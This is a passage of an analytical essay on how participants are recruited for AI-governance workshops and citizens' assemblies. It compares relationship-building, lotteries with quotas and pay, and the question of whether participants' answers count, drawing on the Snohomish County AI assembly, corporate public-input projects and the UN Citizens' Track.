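- **Training and careers.** Computer scientists seldom learn how to approach community groups, and their employers reward technical results.

An organisation that doesn't reply may be busy or may distrust universities, and the researcher usually cannot tell which. The same is true of Munarini's eight absent registrants. Calling people who stay away "hard to reach" blames them for their absence, and De, Kanthawala and Maddox (2025) call the label a myth in the title of their paper on recruiting outside rich Western populations. In Kim and colleagues' summary of that paper, researchers succeed with these groups when they adapt to the setting and start from what people need and the technology they already use.

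The interviewees described many failed recruitment attempts but seldom reported them in their papers. For 20 of the 37 projects, the published account left out how the researchers had recruited at least one group. Kim and colleagues want researchers to record refusals and non-responses as well as successes, because the refusals and non-responses would show which communities are missing and perhaps why.

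The gap also weakens the case for relationships. If researchers mostly publish projects that drew participants, nobody can say how often months of volunteering are followed by a workshop nobody attends. A fair test would compare attendance at similar workshops with and without that preparation. None of these studies did so, which makes a paper like Munarini's more valuable than its four participants would suggest.

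### People who already have connections

Even if relationships bring people in, they may not bring in the people a workshop wants to hear from. Harrington and colleagues wanted to hear from Black and Latino residents on lower incomes about city technology. Of the 37 people who filled in their questionnaire, 34 had been to college and only one identified as Latino. Average household income was between $60,000 and $69,000. Another 18 participants did not fill it in and may have been different. Still, partners who knew the neighbourhood well seem to have brought in many of its better-educated residents.

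Professional networks can narrow the group much further. For *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) held four three-hour workshops in Montréal between January and May 2024 on how to involve citizens at every stage of building an AI system. The twenty participants were nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates, many of them from the city's AI institutes and universities. Each session had between five and nine people, so some participants must have come more than once. Mushkani and colleagues point out that no lay citizens took part. One participant said that decisions should move closer to the communities that live with the results, but nobody had been recruited from those communities.

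CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, used government money to run a larger series of ten "AI & Society" workshops in eight cities between March 2019 and January 2020, with about 25 people at each. Rasky (2022), in *Workshopping AI*, objects that CIFAR called these events inclusive while inviting only experts, officials, activists and "community leaders". Workshop leaders recruited participants from their own professional networks. In Rasky's view, this left out the people who bear most of AI's harms and know things about its effects that experts do not.

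Rasky worked from CIFAR's own reports, which show whom CIFAR meant to invite but give few details about individual participants. The reports therefore do not support Rasky's further claim that everyone who came had considerable political and economic power, which seems unlikely to be true of every activist.

A community-based researcher could fairly reply that neither workshop series followed the tradition's principles, because the organisers used relationships they already had, and academics mostly know other professionals. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a very different project in the same city, in which Mushkani also took part. Over two years, researchers worked with 30 community organisations on a dataset of what residents want from public spaces. The communities supplied 634 concepts, which the researchers reduced to six criteria for comparing images of streets and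 squares. The project involved people whom the 2024 workshops left out, but it took much longer than the workshops, which lasted four afternoons.

Kim's interviewees knew about this problem, and it was one reason they kept making cold calls. One said that relying on personal contacts, who would probably agree, would be much easier, but that researchers who did so would end up "talking to the same people with the same interests". *Accessing the community*, about a study in a deprived area, describes another approach: combining advertisements, street surveys, and introductions from local gatekeepers and earlier participants to get a varied group.

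A partner can also have power over the people it brings. In the Chicago health workshops, residents played down problems such as mould because they feared losing their leases, and at first they saw the researchers as allies of the building's management. An employer or a job centre could probably fill a workshop on hiring, but the participants might be reluctant to criticise how it selects people. The youth association had the advantage of having no such power over anyone.

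### What this means for a workshop with a borrowed partner

This view predicts that many of the people who register for a single workshop advertised on social media will stay away. Signing up takes a minute, and nobody they know will notice if they don't come. A partner's good reputation may persuade people to register, but it does less to get them to attend a workshop run by someone they have never met. The view doesn't predict how many will come. Harrington and colleagues, for example, report how many people attended their workshops but not how many signed up.

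This view also predicts that the people who do come will tend to have a personal tie to the organiser, the partner or another participant. Munarini's two unregistered participants may be examples, if a friend or someone at the association told them about the session. Asking them how they had heard of it would have been an easy way to check.

Supporters of this view would expect a reminder to help only a little, because it would still come from a stranger. Trials can test this. If reminders or payment alone fill workshops, then Munarini's problem was mainly practical and she did not need months of volunteering.

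The advice to build relationships first is hard to follow for a doctoral student with little money and a deadline. One of Kim's interviewees suggested that senior academics should maintain long-term ties with several organisations and find projects within them for their students. The student would still rely on someone else's relationship, but the organisation would have reason to trust the academic. A first workshop can also start a relationship, even if few people attend. One of Munarini's four participants helped her run the next session, which eleven people attended, although two sessions are too few to tell how much of the increase was due to the helper.

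More time with the association would probably have brought in more of its members and their friends, but it would not have reached a job applicant who belongs to no association, follows none on social media and knows nobody who does.

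## The view that participants should be drawn by lot and paid

A letter to a random address can reach that applicant. Theorists of deliberative democracy, who think a public decision is more legitimate when citizens have reasoned about it together, want governments to recruit this way. They would worry less about the number of people at Munarini's workshop than about the fact that all four had volunteered, since a group of forty volunteers would also have been self-selected.

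### The argument for a lottery

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, is known for the deliberative poll. He surveys a random sample of the public, gives them balanced briefing papers, lets them question experts and talk in small groups, and then surveys them again. He wants to learn what people would say about a subject if they had considered it properly, which respondents to an ordinary poll may hardly have done. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, goes further and would give randomly selected citizens a share in making law.

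The argument for a lottery and pay starts with who attends open meetings. Mackey Guenther used to collect residents' comments on planning for the city of Edmonds, near Seattle. In KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), he says that older, retired homeowners are often overrepresented at such events, while younger working families are missing. A lottery gives both groups the same chance of an invitation, and pay and childcare make it easier for the families to accept. Participants then need information and time, because a lottery also picks people who have never thought about the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds other conditions from the same tradition: people must be able to speak and be heard on roughly equal terms, and outsiders must be able to trace the outcome back to the discussion.

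Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made this case for AI in particular in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, gives as a reason that a few people at each company decide behind closed doors how AI systems may behave.

A problem with Fishkin's idea is that after several days of study, participants no longer think like the public they came from. Their conclusions show what the public might think under better conditions, and people who did not take part may reasonably ask why those conclusions should bind them.

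### How organisers draw a panel

Assembly organisers can't compel people to take part, as courts can with juries, so they select participants in two stages. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes these as a mass invitation by post, followed by a lottery among those who volunteer.

Inviting people by lot is harder without a national list of residents. Germany has none, because each municipality keeps its own register. For a national assembly on nutrition, the organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to residents of no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident of the country the same chance of getting one. Britain and the United States have no population register, so organisers there usually write to addresses.

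Most people invited by letter don't volunteer. Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,700 people volunteered for 110 places. That is just under 6 volunteers for every 100 households, and a smaller share of the adults living in them. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article on US civic assemblies, mentions rates of up to 15 per cent outside the US.

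Volunteers give their age, gender, education and similar details. The organisers set a minimum and maximum number of members from each group, and a computer randomly picks one of the possible panels that meet all these quotas.

Vincent Jacquet (2017) interviewed Belgians who had been drawn by lot for a deliberative event and declined to take part. Some had no time or kept to their private lives. Others felt unqualified, disliked speaking at meetings, had given up on politics, or doubted that the event would change anything. Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010) found a more hopeful pattern in the United States, where the people most interested in deliberating were those least likely to take part in ordinary party politics. The two findings are compatible because Neblo's team mainly studied willingness, and people who are willing to take part may still lack the time.

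### What quotas can and cannot correct

If so few people accept, self-selection returns at the second stage. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. An invented example shows how large the problem can be.

Suppose a county invites 10,000 people, of whom 30 per cent have a degree. Half of the graduates and half of the non-graduates distrust the county government. Graduates are three times as likely as non-graduates to accept, and people who trust the government are three times as likely as those who don't. If 1 per cent of distrustful non-graduates accept, the rate is 3 per cent for trusting non-graduates, 3 per cent for distrustful graduates and 9 per cent for trusting graduates. That makes 320 volunteers, from whom the county draws 40 members with a quota for education.

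| | Of the 10,000 invited | Of the 320 volunteers | Of the 40 members, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a degree | 30% | 56% | 30% |
| Distrust the county government | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The quota fully corrects the group's educational mix but doesn't change its share of distrustful people. If distrust had been much more common among non-graduates, seating more of them would have raised that share. Quotas correct only the traits that organisers measure and any traits correlated with them.

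People's attitudes are often only loosely related to their demographic traits. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) simulated panels of 40 drawn from a pool of people whose concern about climate change was known. It measured error as roughly the share of seats that would have to change hands for the panel to match the intended spread of concern. With a plain random draw, the error averaged 9.4 per cent, or nearly four seats. With quotas on gender, age, area type, ethnicity, disability, education and region, it was 9.5 per cent, and adding a quota on political alignment only reduced it to 9.1 per cent. A quota on climate concern itself reduced it to about 3.5 per cent. An assembly on AI could ask volunteers how they feel about AI and set a quota for that, provided a survey had shown how the whole population feels.

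Flanigan and colleagues correct for differences in acceptance rates more directly. A person's chance of getting a seat is the chance of accepting multiplied by the chance that the computer then picks them. To equalise everyone's chance of a seat, the computer has to favour volunteers from groups that rarely accept. In the example, 40 seats for 10,000 people give each person a 0.4 per cent chance. A trusting graduate who volunteers should therefore have a 4.4 per cent chance of selection, and a distrustful non-graduate a 40 per cent chance. This would restore distrustful people to half the seats.

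Nobody can observe these acceptance rates directly, so Flanigan and colleagues estimate them by comparing the volunteers for a real panel with public survey data. The method still depends on traits that both sources record. It also cannot help with people who would never accept, because the volunteers include no such people to favour.

People also drop out after the draw. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares dropout across 25 assemblies and finds that it differs between groups, so a panel that met its quotas when it was selected may not meet them when it convenes. The paper proposes choosing alternates based on who is likely to drop out.

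### The assembly in Snohomish County

In 2026, Snohomish County, an area north of Seattle with more than 870,000 residents, held what its organisers believed was the first US civic assembly (or citizens' assembly) on AI. The assembly considered how the county government should use AI. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), the county council had voted 3–1 for the process the previous July. Council members Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, suggested the subject, which Nehring thought less polarising than most.

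Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations. It posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It then drew 40 members with a selection tool called Panel, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Civic Genius's director, Jillian Youngblood, told *A New Way to Hear from the Public* that 32 of them came on the first day and 29 took part in the final weekend. The organisers sent more than 500 letters for each person who finished.

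New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for an event about the assembly, says that 40 residents deliberated for more than 1,000 hours. Forty were selected and 29 finished. Those 29 gave about 40 hours each, which roughly matches the total. Each received $500, or about $12.50 an hour, which is less than Washington's minimum wage of $17.13, and the organisers also provided childcare. Even so, a fifth of those selected did not appear on the first day. Absence was far higher at Munarini's workshop, which eight in ten registrants missed, but they had only filled in a form, while the Snohomish members had answered a letter and agreed to three weekends.

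Over the first weekend, in May, the members heard from specialists and studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including one that helps 911 operators decide what to ask a caller. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, such as a caller reporting a heart attack to an AI phone system that didn't treat the call as urgent, and drafted recommendations based on what they had noticed. In June they edited the drafts together and voted anonymously, with each recommendation needing 80 per cent support.

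Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they had used AI to answer an email, and an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. The one unanimous recommendation would allow the county to use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem, which is close to the "Question Zero" that Munarini put to her participants. Another, with over 95 per cent support, would have a county employee check any algorithm's result that harms a resident and offer a way to appeal. Like Munarini's indicators, this recommendation names a role and an action, so people picked by lot can produce the kind of output she wanted, given forty hours.

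A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees rather than to replace whole departments got 79 per cent of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the threshold. A yes vote from any of the eleven selected residents who left early or never came could have changed the result.

The council's response so far is modest. The Herald had expected the council to say which proposals it would adopt and why. Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt them all, but that filing them away would be disappointing. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reports that the council formally recognised the assembly members' work in July, after they had presented their report. New America's announcement of its November event, at which both councillors were due to speak, mentions the 35 recommendations but no county decision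 on them.

### Three formats

Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, separates three kinds of event that people often lump together. Davies, in *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, sets them out as follows:

| | Community conversation | Community assembly | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
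| Length | 1.5–3 hours | 4–16 hours over 1–2 days | 30–40 hours over 4–6 days |
| Recruitment | open invitation | deliberate invitations, aiming for variety | by lot, to match the population |
| People | whoever attends | 15–50 | 30–100 |
| Output | questions and views, noted as they arise | individual and shared views, and actions | a report with recommendations |

The names for these groups are not standard. The City of Boulder's *City and County Celebrate Completion of Boulder’s First Community Assembly* uses "community assembly" for 43 randomly selected people who met over seven Saturdays, a group that fits Davies's term "citizens' assembly".

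Munarini's session had the length and recruitment method of a community conversation. But she wanted variety, as in a community assembly, and indicators for auditing AI systems, which are closer to the recommendations of a citizens' assembly. Four people took part for 115 minutes, which adds up to less than eight hours of participants' time, compared with more than a thousand in Snohomish County. Someone who accepts Davies's scheme would conclude that she asked too much of a short event, whatever the turnout.

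Davies tried the shortest format, a one-hour session at a Women's Institute meeting in an English village hall. Attendance was easy to secure because the women were coming to their monthly meeting anyway, and 31 took part. He spent about half the time on pictures of AI, a quiz and a demonstration. He had planned for the women to discuss their messages to decision-makers and vote on the most important, but time ran short and he only collected the message cards, which 15 people handed in. Some participants also felt that he had pushed them towards accepting AI, though he had meant to leave room for rejecting it. The session produced honest reactions and some good questions, but no agreed position that a government could act on.

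### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal for a lottery concerns AI safety. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that such agreement won't stop the AI race because neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow down first.

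Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare. They would all prefer a share of the stag, but hunters will leave for a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do.

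A hypothetical example shows why trust matters so much here. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a lab, racing ahead is worth 6, and slowing down while others race is worth nothing. The lab should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that all its rivals will too. If it has four rivals, and each independently has an 85 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is 52 per cent, so the lab races. At 90 per cent each, the chance is 66 per cent, so the lab slows down. A small gain in confidence changes the outcome without coercion.

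Landemore and Tang think that this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators can do the verifying, but a rival government has little reason to trust the result when labs hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments. This division of work seems sensible. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* likewise says that assemblies can set safety norms but are unsuited to diagnosing technical incidents, which need specialists and quick answers.

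The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang say it is one, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. But a government that thinks the danger is small and the lead valuable would rather race even if it were sure its rivals had slowed down, so no witness would change its mind. The assembly might still matter if its members' judgement changed what people in power think about the danger of AI, but it would then work by persuasion rather than assurance.

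Selection would also be much harder than in one county. There is no worldwide register to draw names from, acceptance rates would differ between countries as well as within them, and some governments might control who could accept. Whoever ran the draw would also need the trust of governments that distrust evaluators paid by labs.

To address the problem of time, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes starting with an online consultation through the large AI companies' own chatbots, which could produce a draft statement within months. People would then test the draft in live online discussions, and national assemblies would feed into a global one with the power to ratify, amend or replace it. Landemore concedes that participants in the first stage might not represent humanity, which would limit its legitimacy, but responds that most early democratic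 constitutions were written by men alone and corrected by later generations.

Small workshops could have a place in such a scheme. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) outlined a global assembly whose randomly selected core would work alongside community assemblies that people organise for themselves.

### Cost, small groups and the choice of question

Few organisers can afford a lottery or payments. In Snohomish County, paying $500 to each of the 29 people who finished came to $14,500, not counting the letters, childcare, selection and eight facilitators. Munarini had no budget, so even a small lottery would have been out of her reach. If 3 per cent of people accept and 80 per cent of those selected turn up, an organiser needs to send over 400 letters to get ten participants, and several times as many to have enough volunteers to apply quotas. More people might accept an invitation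 to a two-hour session than to three weekends, but most of the letters would still go to people outside the age group Munarini wanted.

Supporters can reply that cost should be proportionate to the decision. A county about to spend millions on software can afford an assembly, and a doctoral student who wants to test a definition doesn't need one.

A representative sample also gives small groups few seats. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population gets two seats out of 40. The voting rule can make this worse. With 29 voters and an 80 per cent threshold, a proposal needs 24 votes and six people can block it, so two members can't pass or block anything on their own. They have to persuade the others, which may take a lot of explaining if only they have experienced the harm.

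Organisers can give such groups more seats than their share, though this weakens the claim that the panel mirrors the public. They can also invite members of the group to give evidence, as experts do, or draw lots within the affected group. For AI hiring tools, that group would be job applicants. A public employment service could contact them, but no register lists the applicants whom software has treated unfairly. Munarini's workshop was aimed entirely at people who may face discrimination, an advantage that a general lottery lacks.

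The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on lotteries and on deliberation more broadly, and argues that researchers should study the lasting publics through which people act together. An assembly disbands after its last weekend. The Snohomish members exchanged telephone numbers, whereas the graphic workers in UTOPIA returned to a union that could bargain over what they had designed.

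I expect participants would object most to somebody else choosing the question. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, joined the Snohomish assembly largely because of AI's effects on the environment. She told KNKX that the facilitators were "very dismissive" of this topic and kept steering the group back to the county's own use of AI. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix.

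Youngblood's defence was that the group had to concentrate on its set question and on what the county directly controls. But data centres were partly within the county's control. In late June, less than three weeks after the assembly's final vote, the council paused their development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The facilitators had therefore cut short discussion of a matter the council was about to decide, though nothing in the article connects the pause to the assembly.

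Organisers also choose the witnesses. The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members wrote rules for employees they could not question, and several members complained about this. One specialist who did speak runs Civic Marketplace, a public procurement company that later supported and helped write *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. The article is therefore not an independent source on the assembly's quality, though it reports lower attendance than the "40 residents" in other accounts.

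A fixed question is useful because a council can act only on answers that fall within its powers. But a facilitator who held the Örebro railway workers to their first question, about the timing of repairs, might have kept them from reaching a more important one. The German-speaking region of Belgium lets citizens share in choosing the question. Since 2019, a permanent citizens' council, made up of people who served in earlier assemblies, has decided what the next assembly will discuss.

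## The view that people need to see that their answers count

Letting citizens choose the question does little for them if nobody has to act on the answer. Critics of public participation think that many workshops affect no decision, that people can often tell this in advance, and that those who stay at home are being sensible. Some critics also think attending can do harm, because an organisation can present a workshop as proof that the public agreed to a decision the organisation had already made.

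In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out when it makes sense to vote, and their reasoning fits workshops too. A person takes part if

*pB* + *D* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that taking part changes the outcome, and *B* is what that change is worth to the person. *D* is what they get from taking part regardless of the outcome, such as company or a sense of having done their duty, and *C* is the cost in time, travel and lost earnings.

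For a workshop, *p* is the chance of changing what the group says multiplied by the chance that someone in power acts on it. One participant in a group of four can easily change what the group says, but *p* can still be small. If the participant has a one in four chance of suggesting an indicator nobody else would have thought of, and there is a one in a hundred chance that auditors adopt it, *p* is 1 in 400. If the indicator would save the participant ten hours of pointless job applications, the expected benefit is a minute and a half, much less than the afternoon they would give up to attend.

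The calculation changes for someone who cares about other applicants. If the same invented indicator would save 10,000 people an hour each, the expected benefit is 25 hours. A person thinking only of their own job search can therefore reasonably stay away, but a more public-spirited person may have good reason to come even when *p* is small. If nobody will ever act on the result, *p* is zero and *D* is the only reason for either of them to come.

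### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked the ways officials involved residents according to how much power the residents gained.

| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's category |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | residents run the programme | citizen power |
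| 7. Delegated power | residents have the main say over a plan | citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | residents and officials negotiate and share decisions | citizen power |
| 5. Placation | a few residents join a committee, but officials can outvote or ignore them | tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | residents give opinions, with no assurance that these will count | tokenism |
| 3. Informing | officials explain their plans, with no way for residents to answer | tokenism |
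| 2. Therapy | officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem and try to correct them | non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | residents sit on advisory committees that exist to win their support | non-participation |

Arnstein admitted this was a simplification. Neither residents nor officials are a single bloc, and she thought a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) uses the ladder to sort methods that people in the AI industry had mentioned to the researchers. It puts workshops and consultation under tokenism, surveys under non-participation (though Arnstein herself counted them as consultation), and citizens' juries and participatory design under citizen power. Sorting by method is risky because the same method can give people a lot of power or none. A council can ignore a citizens' jury as easily as a survey, while UTOPIA's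 workshops had a union's backing.

### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn AI researchers against "participation-washing", which means using public participation to make a decision look shared when participants could not affect it. They distinguish three kinds of participation:

- **Work.** People label images, solve the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from bots, or simply click on things, and companies use the results to train AI systems. Many of these people are unpaid and don't know they are contributing.
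- **Consultation.** Designers hold a short workshop or hackathon and make no lasting commitment to the people who come.
- **Justice.** Designers and communities form a long partnership from which both benefit. Sloane and colleagues doubt that this is possible inside a company that profits from people's data.

Consultation can become a formality when the law requires it. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, and the experts who run them may ignore what residents say. Sloane and colleagues still think consultation can be useful if organisers design it for a particular setting and record how it went. They also propose a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation, where Munarini's account of a nearly empty room would fit well.

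Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, find that participation in AI still tends to be brief and consultative. Christina Harrington also co-wrote the study of the Chicago workshops. The 2026 paper points to a difficulty specific to large AI models, which others have called a "participatory ceiling". A workshop produces knowledge about one place and one group, while companies want a single model that works everywhere.

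### Refusal as an answer

Arnstein's ladder has no rung for people who decide not to take part. Birhane and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People* that abstention, collective refusal and silent protest are forms of participation. Their example is a 2018 project in New Zealand in which Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The speakers then refused to share the recordings with companies, arguing that sharing would let outsiders with no connection to the language shape its future, and that any technology built on the recordings should come from Māori people and benefit them first.

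Birhane and colleagues contrast this with a volunteer network of more than 400 people, from over 20 countries, who built translation tools for African languages. The volunteers defined the research together and voted on meeting agendas. But having power within a project doesn't guarantee control over its results. Companies with far more computing power can use the network's results too, and may profit more than the speakers of those languages do.

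The Māori refusal was collective, public and backed by reasons. The eight people who registered for Munarini's workshop but didn't attend gave no reasons, so there is little basis for calling their absence a protest. Some may have thought the workshop pointless, and others may have been ill. An organiser who wants to learn about refusals has to give people a way to explain them, such as an anonymous form that the partner association posts afterwards.

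### Why AI companies seldom asked

Groves and colleagues, then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed twelve people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, and most of the twelve already had an interest in participation. Nearly all approved of it in principle, but they described many reasons why their companies did little:

- It was expensive, and its benefits were hard to quantify. Staff who wanted to make a product fairer often had to present this as a way to raise revenue.
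- It was nobody's job in particular, and companies did not reward the people who took it on.
- Publishing the results could reveal commercial secrets or bring bad publicity.
- Members of the public can discuss a specific product, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and staff did not know what to ask about it.

One interviewee remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The interviewee also said that five years of critical headlines had not affected their company's share price or revenue. When companies did consult outsiders, they usually chose experts. Groves and colleagues conclude that participation in these companies gave the public no power to decide anything.

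Twelve interviews cannot show what a whole industry does, and some interviewees may have been unwilling to discuss their employers' projects. But most of them cared about participation, so their colleagues had probably done even less of it. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Groves (2023) predicted that companies would turn to cheaper methods, such as the kind of online polling Meta had tried.

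That prediction has held up well. *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People* (Young, 2025) describes forums that Meta ran with Stanford for thousands of people around the world. Participants discussed questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young admires the scale but finds the results abstract, and worries that the opinions of people with little at stake can outweigh those of the people a system is most likely to harm.

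### What Anthropic and OpenAI did with the answers

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a list of principles that they use to judge their own answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what the principles should be. Participants voted online on each other's statements and could add their own.

According to *C3AI* (2025), the organisers then used the votes to select statements, grouped them, rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained and tested a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project's four leaders, two from each organisation, did the rewriting. Participants therefore supplied and ranked the ideas but did not write or approve the final text.

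The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did about as well in language and mathematics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees this process as a way towards more democratic AI, but warns that it lets the majority choose the principles for everyone. *C3AI* points out that nobody had yet checked how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle, so people whose statements made it into the constitution could not be sure that the model followed them.

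The public's model was an experiment and did not replace Anthropic's product. But when the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it had added a principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people. Anthropic alone decided which principles to adopt, and this was a small but real change for the effort of 1,000 people. It also shows that a majority will sometimes support a principle that mainly helps a minority.

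In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One team used example cases to make vague rules more precise, and another looked for policies that different groups could all support. In OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk, Teddy Lee explains that the company then formed a team to build public input into its models' behaviour. Lee's reasons included trust, the danger of leaving such choices to a small group, and sales, since a model that suits local values is easier to sell abroad. Groves's interviewees said they had to make this kind of business case.

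In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people in many countries judged possible answers to contentious questions. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed the Model Spec in some cases and postponed or rejected changes in others.

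Since Groves's interviews, companies have asked many more people and have sometimes changed a rule in response. But they still choose the questions, interpret the answers and decide what to adopt, so both exercises count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Birhane and colleagues would add that more participants cannot fix this. In a democracy, decision-makers are accountable to citizens, who have a right to shape the rules they live under, and a company cannot give its decisions that kind of authority by asking people for advice.

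Public bodies can respond better to advice they have asked for. In 2025 England's Department for Education commissioned a project in which teachers used a toolkit to hold classroom discussions about generative AI. More than 1,000 students contributed over six weeks, and many stressed that AI should not replace their relationships with teachers. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reports that the project led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. Davies's organisation, Connected by Data, has an interest in the project's reputation, but the account is plausible because the students' answers went to a department that had asked for them and could act on them. By contrast, the Snohomish assembly's recommendations had received praise but no reported decision.

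### The Citizens' Track in Geneva

Most community workshops on AI have no department expecting their results. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began in 2026, aims to bring those results into international talks. Its first target was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments and other organisations that met in Geneva on 6–7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, over 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers.

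In 2023 Connected by Data brought together eleven randomly selected people to follow the UK's AI Safety Summit and make recommendations. Davies and Tennison (2025) write in *The Participatory Turn* that this kind of work was still "firmly on the margin" at the Paris summit two years later. The Track's white paper, summarised by Davies in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, therefore recommends that forums create "docking points", set places in their proceedings where officials hear and consider the results of public deliberation.

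The Track's supporters also had doubts. More than 50 people joined the first online meeting, which Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation held with the Swiss foreign ministry. Some were sceptical of the UN because of reports that critical speeches at its AI for Good summit had been censored. Others feared that "multistakeholder" talks, which include companies and campaign groups as well as governments, mostly help those with money and specialist knowledge.

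In Davies's submission to the UN, the Track asked for exhibition space at the first Dialogue, speaking slots there for people from earlier public panels, and video links through which citizens could question officials. In the longer term, it wanted a place on the agenda for a transnational citizens' assembly and a record of how public input had affected the talks.

It got much less than that. Davies had put the case to the organisers in March, in a speaking slot shared with Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield, according to his notes for the consultation. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that in July the Track had a breakfast roundtable that counted as an official side event, a workshop at the UN's Palais des Nations and a stand at AI for Good. The roundtable took place at the Geneva Graduate Institute, not in the Dialogue's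 main sessions. The workshop was on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. It closed a day of meetings that drew 180 people, mostly professionals in the field, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a plenary slot for a citizens' panel or a live link.

The official results were no more encouraging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of the co-chairs' summary, lists four areas of growing agreement. None mentions deliberation by citizens, and one is the need for more "multistakeholder engagement", the term that had worried the Track's supporters.

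Established campaign groups also struggled to be heard. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions praise the co-chairs but say that governments engaged too little with everyone else directly, and that there were too few women and Indigenous people. According to the Global Network Initiative's event report, participants at the 8 July meetings complained that UN forums don't show how outside input affects the outcome.

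It is also unclear what a docking point would have given citizens access to. The Dialogue exists to exchange views. In *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026) praise its inclusiveness but see "a glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose. A citizen who spoke in plenary would have addressed ministers, but the ministers were not there to make binding decisions.

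The Citizens' Track is now preparing for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its organisers hope hundreds of community assemblies will contribute, and in September 2026 the Track began holding workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies. At the end of July, the next stage still had no dedicated budget. Davies argues that a clear promise from the UN to listen would attract money and organisers. Without it, the Track has to ask hundreds of communities to prepare answers for a forum that has not agreed to consider them, which is what the critics object to.

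### Munarini's workshop on the ladder

ARIA, the hiring tool in Munarini's workshop, was fictional, so no employer was seeking advice on how to improve it. No real manager, auditor or regulator had agreed to read the indicators or respond to them. As a way to influence hiring, the workshop falls short even of consultation, because nobody with power over hiring had asked for the participants' views.

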